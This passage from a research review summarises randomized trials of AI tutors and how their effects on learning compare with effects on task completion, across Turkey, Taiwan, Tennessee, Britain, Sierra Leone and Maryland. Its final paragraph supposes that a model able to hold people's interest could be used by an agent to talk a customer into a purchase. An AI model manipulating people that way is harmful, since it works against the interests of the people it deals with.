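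Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD). The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). The AI group was also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for about a fifth of the initial gain. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the smaller gain is more trustworthy in that respect.

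Students with and without AI spent equally long on the task, but those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things, but 9%, roughly six people, had it do the work for them. Graders rated these six students' essays 1.5 SD above those of students without AI. A week later, writing without AI, the six scored 0.14 SD below the students who had never had it. Six people are too few to settle anything, but this is what one would expect if the AI had written the essays and the students had learned little from them.

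Together with the Turkish trial, this result shows that a plain chatbot can help or harm unaided learning. Pupils practising set problems could ask for each answer and move on. Students learning an unfamiliar topic had more use for explanations, and they knew they would be tested afterwards.

### Choosing the next problem

In the trials so far, the learner decided what to ask. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested software that decides what the learner practises. They ran a five-month course in the programming language Python at ten high schools in Taipei and analysed the results of 770 pupils. Everyone had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a pupil had made a real effort. Half the pupils worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a program chose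 each problem for the other half:

1. The program describes a pupil's skill in the current topic with three numbers: how well they perform at the start, how well they could perform after all the practice, and how quickly they improve.
2. It starts with a guess based on a survey, the pupil's earlier work and data from a pilot study.
3. After each problem, a language model reads the pupil's code and conversation. It estimates how many serious attempts they made and how productively they used the chatbot. Adding spaces to a line of code doesn't count as a serious attempt, and asking what a command does counts as more productive than asking for the answer.
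4. The program keeps many possible sets of the three numbers and uses this evidence to revise how likely each one is.
5. It simulates many sequences of future problems, finds the one that should leave the pupil performing best, and sets the first problem in that sequence. After the pupil's next attempt, it plans again.

The program chooses only among four levels of difficulty, but pupils whose problems it chose scored 0.15 SD higher on a final exam taken on paper with no devices. The plausible range is about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. Almost all the benefit went to beginners, who gained 0.22 SD, while pupils who already knew some Python gained 0.01 SD. Chung and colleagues equate the overall gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that figure is based on typical yearly progress on other tests, so it is a rough guide for a Python course. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows the value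 of choosing problems well but can't show whether the chatbot helped.

The software keeps the learner model separate from the search for a lesson, as Zhu's formula does. It plans ahead and then replans, a method that comes from control engineering and is not specific to people. One could replace the three numbers with a description of an AI student and use the same search to choose that student's training problems. This fits the view that teaching is one skill with a replaceable learner model.

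The cause of the gain may be more specific to people. Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but pupils with the adaptive program spent more time on the platform and made more attempts. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the extra time accounted for essentially the whole improvement. They didn't randomly assign how long pupils worked, so they don't treat this as proof of the cause. But if the extra time was the cause, the program taught better mainly by encouraging pupils to keep working, which an AI student doesn't need.

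### Help after a mistake

A tutor can also help at the moment a pupil makes a mistake. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. In March 2026, the pupils spent one class period practising maths on a platform called NUMI, where they watched short videos and answered questions. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI tutor, and the others saw a worked solution after each wrong answer.

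NUMI's tutor was designed around pupils' errors. If a pupil didn't know how to start, it could offer two first steps, one correct and one based on a plausible misconception. After a mistake, it took the pupil through the solution step by step. The researchers also required a random half of pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. They expected this rule to give pupils a reason to use the tutor properly, since an answer copied from it would not help with the next question.

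About a week later, pupils took a four-question test without the tutor. Two questions were on the topic they had practised and two on a topic that other pupils had practised instead. Comparing scores on the two pairs separates what pupils learned on NUMI from what they already knew.

Among pupils without the AI tutor, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points and added almost seven minutes to the time spent on the first exercise. But a week later they did no better than pupils without the rule. Some may have reached three in a row by luck or by getting used to similar questions, and others may have understood the method and then forgotten it.

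The AI tutor had nearly the opposite effect. Pupils got through less work but recovered better from mistakes. Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, but took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. A week later, 40.2% of them got the question matching the first exercise right, compared with 37.0% of pupils without the tutor.

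That difference could be chance (p = 0.065), and it comes from a single question. The researchers had planned to rely on a different comparison, between each pupil's results on practised and unpractised topics (*NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice*, 2026). By that measure, the benefit of combining the tutor with the rule was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But practising the first exercise without either the tutor or the rule raised scores by only about four points, so an extra three would be a good result for one lesson. Oreopoulos has registered a yearlong trial, *AI Tutoring After Mistakes* (2026), that will test pupils without help three to five school weeks after they practise.

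In a smaller trial, the comparison included human tutors. The LearnLM team at Google and the maths platform Eedi report it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, came from five British secondary schools. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, they received either a pre-written hint or a live chat. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages. In others LearnLM drafted them and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The pupil then tried the same question again, and later moved on to the next topic:

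| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils' performance on the next topic is the better measure of learning, since they can get the same question right by remembering the conversation. Pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic than those tutored by humans, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's. The 74, an education news site, reports that pupils did not know whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot, and that conversations with LearnLM lasted longer on average. The extra time may explain some of LearnLM's lead.

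The supervision matters too, because the trial can't show how much pupils would have learned from LearnLM without the tutors' corrections. Tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with at most two characters changed, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Of the edits they made, 44% adjusted the pace and 20% the tone. LearnLM would go on asking pupils to explain their reasoning after they had solved the problem and wanted to leave. The tutors supplied knowledge about children's patience that LearnLM either lacked or did not use.

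### What a gap between the two measures proves

The Turkish trial is good evidence that helping pupils finish tasks and teaching them are different goals, because the plain chatbot raised their practice scores but left them worse at maths. A developer who used practice scores to choose between the chatbot and the textbook would have picked the chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three more experiments with similar results. AI help raised people's scores in maths and reading, but they later performed worse without it and gave up sooner.

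Trials that change only how people use a tool show more clearly where the difference comes from. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave learners the same AI but steered some of them towards using it to learn, for example by requiring them to take notes. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, mostly by 0.13 to 0.22 SD. One of these four used only written guidance, which raised scores by 0.22 SD. Similar guidance in another experiment led students to paste in questions less often but didn't improve their exam scores.

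When two groups differ only in the guidance given to learners, the model has the same abilities in both, so any difference in learning must come from how the learners and the model used those abilities. That fits the view that teaching needs a different goal more than a separate ability. The usual explanation, that people learn more when they do more of the thinking, is plausible but not established. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that trials have randomised the tool or its feedback, not the thinking itself.

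The gap is between two results for the learner, so it doesn't show whether teaching draws on abilities an autonomous agent could not use. The AI reads the circuit diagram with the same skill whether it dictates the pump repair or teaches it. The difference in what the person learns would be just as large if an agent could use every ability the AI drew on.

Performance straight after help is a poor guide to learning, even when the help doesn't come from an AI. NUMI's three-in-a-row rule greatly improved performance during practice but not on the later test. Human tutors in the British trial beat pre-written hints by 26 percentage points when pupils retried the same question, but by less than five on the next topic.

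The absence of a gap also doesn't show that teaching and agents' work depend on the same abilities. A tutor that relied entirely on facts about human forgetting might raise scores by the same amount with and without its help, even though those facts could be useless to an agent.

The guarded tutor in Turkey is the most interesting case for the partial claim because its instructions contained both a goal, to hint instead of answering, and some knowledge about people, in the form of teachers' notes on the mistakes pupils usually make. Bastani and colleagues added both at once, along with the correct solutions, so nobody can tell which of them prevented the harm.

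A new trial could separate the effects of the instruction to hint and the notes on mistakes by giving every tutor the solutions, then randomly adding the instruction, the notes, both or neither. If the notes improved pupils' exam scores, researchers could give the same notes to an agent solving maths problems alone. The agent should do no better with them if the partial claim is right.

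## Why access to an AI tutor has had such different effects

Making AI better at teaching will help people most if weak AI teaching is now the main limit on their learning. Most trials so far gave learners a single supervised session with the AI, which is a poor guide to how they would use it over a term. Three trials from 2026 added an AI tutor to ordinary schooling for two months or more. One found a clear gain in learning, one a small gain, and one a loss.

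### A tutor that pupils seldom asked

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where pupils who are behind in maths attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included practice software without an AI tutor.

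Pupils in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD more over a school year than the others. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised about twice as much. These averages include pupils who had left the remedial sessions because their scores improved. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full second year in the sessions raised scores by about 0.14 SD.

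No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial can't isolate what the tutor added. Oreopoulos and Low compare their result with an earlier study of the website alone, which was not randomised. The estimated gain in that study was 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms that made the best use of the website. The Tennessee pupils gained about 0.0072 SD per hour, so practice alone could account for their progress.

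Records from the second year show how little pupils used it. Nearly all of them (96%) sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median pupil sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days, and contacted it in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages by type (they lightly reworded the typed examples):

| What the pupil sent | Share of messages | Example |
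|---|---|---|
| A bare answer to the tutor's own question | 39.4% | "2 rectangles" |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| A minimal reply or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Something unrelated | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

A tutor that keeps asking questions will get a lot of short replies, so the bare answers aren't necessarily a sign of boredom. But few pupils asked the tutor questions of their own. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically soon after the page loaded, and pupils messaged the tutor no more often than before, so having to click evidently wasn't what had put them off.

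### Gemini in half of the maths lessons

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half of the maths classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Gemini meant to build understanding instead of just giving answers. These classes used it in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, with two pupils to a device. The teacher wrote the opening prompts, introduced the topic, walked round while the pairs worked with Gemini, and then led a discussion of what they had learned.

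The Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the other classes on tests that an outside company wrote and ran, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The researchers had expected modest use, because people often ignore new educational software, but 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for, and classes averaged about 15 hours. Pupils mainly wanted a direct answer in only 5% of the conversations.

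Pupils who started stronger in maths benefited more. The effect rose by about 0.2 SD for each additional standard deviation in starting score. At that rate, a pupil one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and a pupil one standard deviation below average only about 0.06 SD.

The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so part of the gain may come from working in pairs, the lesson's structure, or the excitement of using a tablet. Each school also had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed faults. Google calls the intervention "not a technological fix" and considers the teachers' contribution as essential as Gemini's.

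### Lower grades from an assistant that few students used

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial of an assistant based on GPT-4o at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The assistant answered questions using course materials that the instructor had selected. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, and the researchers randomly chose which instructors' courses got the assistant.

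Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Their recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 SD lower. In the full sample, which also includes courses that the researchers could match only with a similar course, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but this difference falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P < 0.10). The estimated loss was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for other students.

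Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it in just one session. If using it caused the harm, those students would each have to lose about 2.5 SD to pull the whole group's average down by 0.37 SD, enough to take someone from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. For participation, the loss would have to be 6 SD. The assistant also did little tutoring, because it gave direct answers by default and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students instead.

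If the losses are real, something other than use of the assistant must have caused most of them. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to AI in schools, reports that grades fell even among students who never used the assistant, and suggests that having an official one made AI seem more acceptable. Chance is another possibility, because each group had only 15 instructors, who may have differed in how they taught and graded. Skipping online quizzes may also cost students marks even if they learn just as much.

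Bartanen thinks it would be reasonable to dismiss the trial's findings just because students used the assistant so little. That seems right if the finding is that AI tutoring harms learning, but the trial is much better evidence that students will ignore an optional assistant.

### Use, teachers, study time and design

The results match how much learners used the tutor:

| Trial | Who started the conversation | How much learners used the tutor | Effect |
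|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | The teacher, as part of the lesson | 69% reached 12 hours | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Mostly the pupil, during maths practice | Median pupil: in 17% of exercises with a mistake | +0.06 to +0.08 SD |
| Maryland | The student, whenever they liked | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 SD (same course) or −0.29 SD (all courses) |

With only three trials, in different countries and age groups, other explanations could also fit. Time on the software can't fully explain the difference. Tennessee pupils practised for about 11 hours in the second year, compared with 15 in Sierra Leone, yet the gain in Sierra Leone was about three times as large.

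If too little use is the problem, one remedy is to have a person sit with the pupils. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of this remedy with 355 elementary pupils and an AI reading platform. Some pupils worked alone, and others sat in small groups with a human tutor who encouraged them but did not teach reading. Nearly half of the pupils working alone never used the platform, despite having time set aside for it. The pupils working alone averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, while the provider recommends 30. The human tutors added about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second. This came to 22 and 98 extra minutes over the whole trial, and reading scores did not improve.

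Supervision in these trials was light, and in one district the tutors were middle-school pupils. Intensive human tutoring works much better. Oreopoulos and Low estimate its effect at 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year and its cost at several thousand dollars per pupil, compared with about $15 for Khan Academy and Khanmigo. A Stanford brief quoted in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* attributes the success of such programmes partly to "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged".

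Teachers may make more difference when they decide what the AI does. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, helped instructors design their own uses of AI, from practice tutors to simulated clients for students to question. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce these at once or a term later. Scores in supervised exams rose by 0.26 SD when averaged by class and 0.32 SD when averaged by student, though both plausible ranges start just above zero. Attendance, homework and other signs of engagement did not change.

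Li and colleagues say their results differed from those of studies such as Maryland's because instructors controlled the AI's design. Their trial can't confirm this, because it compared instructor-designed AI with no added AI, rather than with a tool designed by someone else. Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they chose the materials and could switch the assistant to its tutoring mode, though most left it as it was.

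Giving AI to teachers can also backfire. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a trial in which teachers got an AI teaching assistant and their students became less motivated. Students whose teachers were already weak also scored lower in final exams. Alp Sungu, the lead author, suspects that teachers were using AI "as a crutch". The teachers in Sierra Leone, by contrast, had to prepare their Gemini lessons and lead the discussion afterwards.

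An AI tutor may also displace existing learning activities, as an October version of the Maryland paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), suggests. But students who used the assistant once or not at all can't have lost much study time to it. And in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that a tutor helped university students preparing for an exam without reducing the effort they put into reading.

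The quality of what the AI replaces probably matters more. In Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers, it replaced half of the maths lessons. In Tennessee, it replaced small-group teaching and other practice software, which may have been nearly as good.

The tutor's design could explain why Maryland's assistant did not help. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Yet Khanmigo and Guided Learning both hold back answers, and pupils seldom used one but worked with the other for hours. Holding back answers may prevent the harm that the plain chatbot did in Turkey, but it also gives a pupil who only wants the answer less reason to use the tutor.

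Other features might make pupils keener to use a tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths tutor that can talk to pupils through a cartoon of their own teacher. Half of the 6,000 pupils in an Arizona school district used it for at least two problems a week, which is a lot for educational software, though only 6% used it for half an hour a week. Regular users scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. Teachers also chose which problems to assign, so the cartoon may not be the reason for the higher use.

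### What a better teacher model would add

None of these trials varied the model while keeping the lessons the same, so they don't directly measure how much the model's teaching ability matters. Of the three, the trial with the largest gain did use models that were strong for their time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3.0 Pro, while the Maryland trial used the older GPT-4o. Pupils might also use a more capable tutor more often, since good help gives them a reason to come back.

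Still, pupils gain less from a better tutor if they rarely use it. As an invented example, suppose a tutor would raise scores by 0.10 SD if pupils consulted it after every mistake, and that the benefit is proportional to use. If they consult it after 17% of mistakes, they gain 0.017 SD. A model that teaches twice as well would raise that to 0.034 SD, but getting pupils to consult the old model after half their mistakes would raise it to 0.05 SD.

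A better model may also most help the pupils who need it least. Stronger pupils gained more in Sierra Leone, and in the Stanford trials the pupils who used the platform on their own tended to be higher achievers. Google says that larger gains for pupils who start behind "will not come for free" from better accuracy, explanation or personalisation. It suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills are the main obstacles.

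Agents might benefit from better teaching ability sooner than people, which weakens the case for advancing it first. If better diagnosis or explanation also helps agents, they can use it as soon as a developer releases the model, but a school first has to find devices, train teachers and make room in the timetable. In the Sierra Leone trial, that meant a day of training for every maths teacher, a device for every two pupils and a monitor in every school.

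But much of what people seem to lack would be of no use to an agent. Timetabled sessions, trained teachers and well-planned lessons would help pupils learn more from existing models without making those models any more capable. Someone who wants people to benefit before agents do could start there. Building a model that holds people's interest better is riskier. It might keep a bored twelve-year-old working on fractions, but an agent could use the same skill to keep a hired worker on a job or talk a customer into a purchase.
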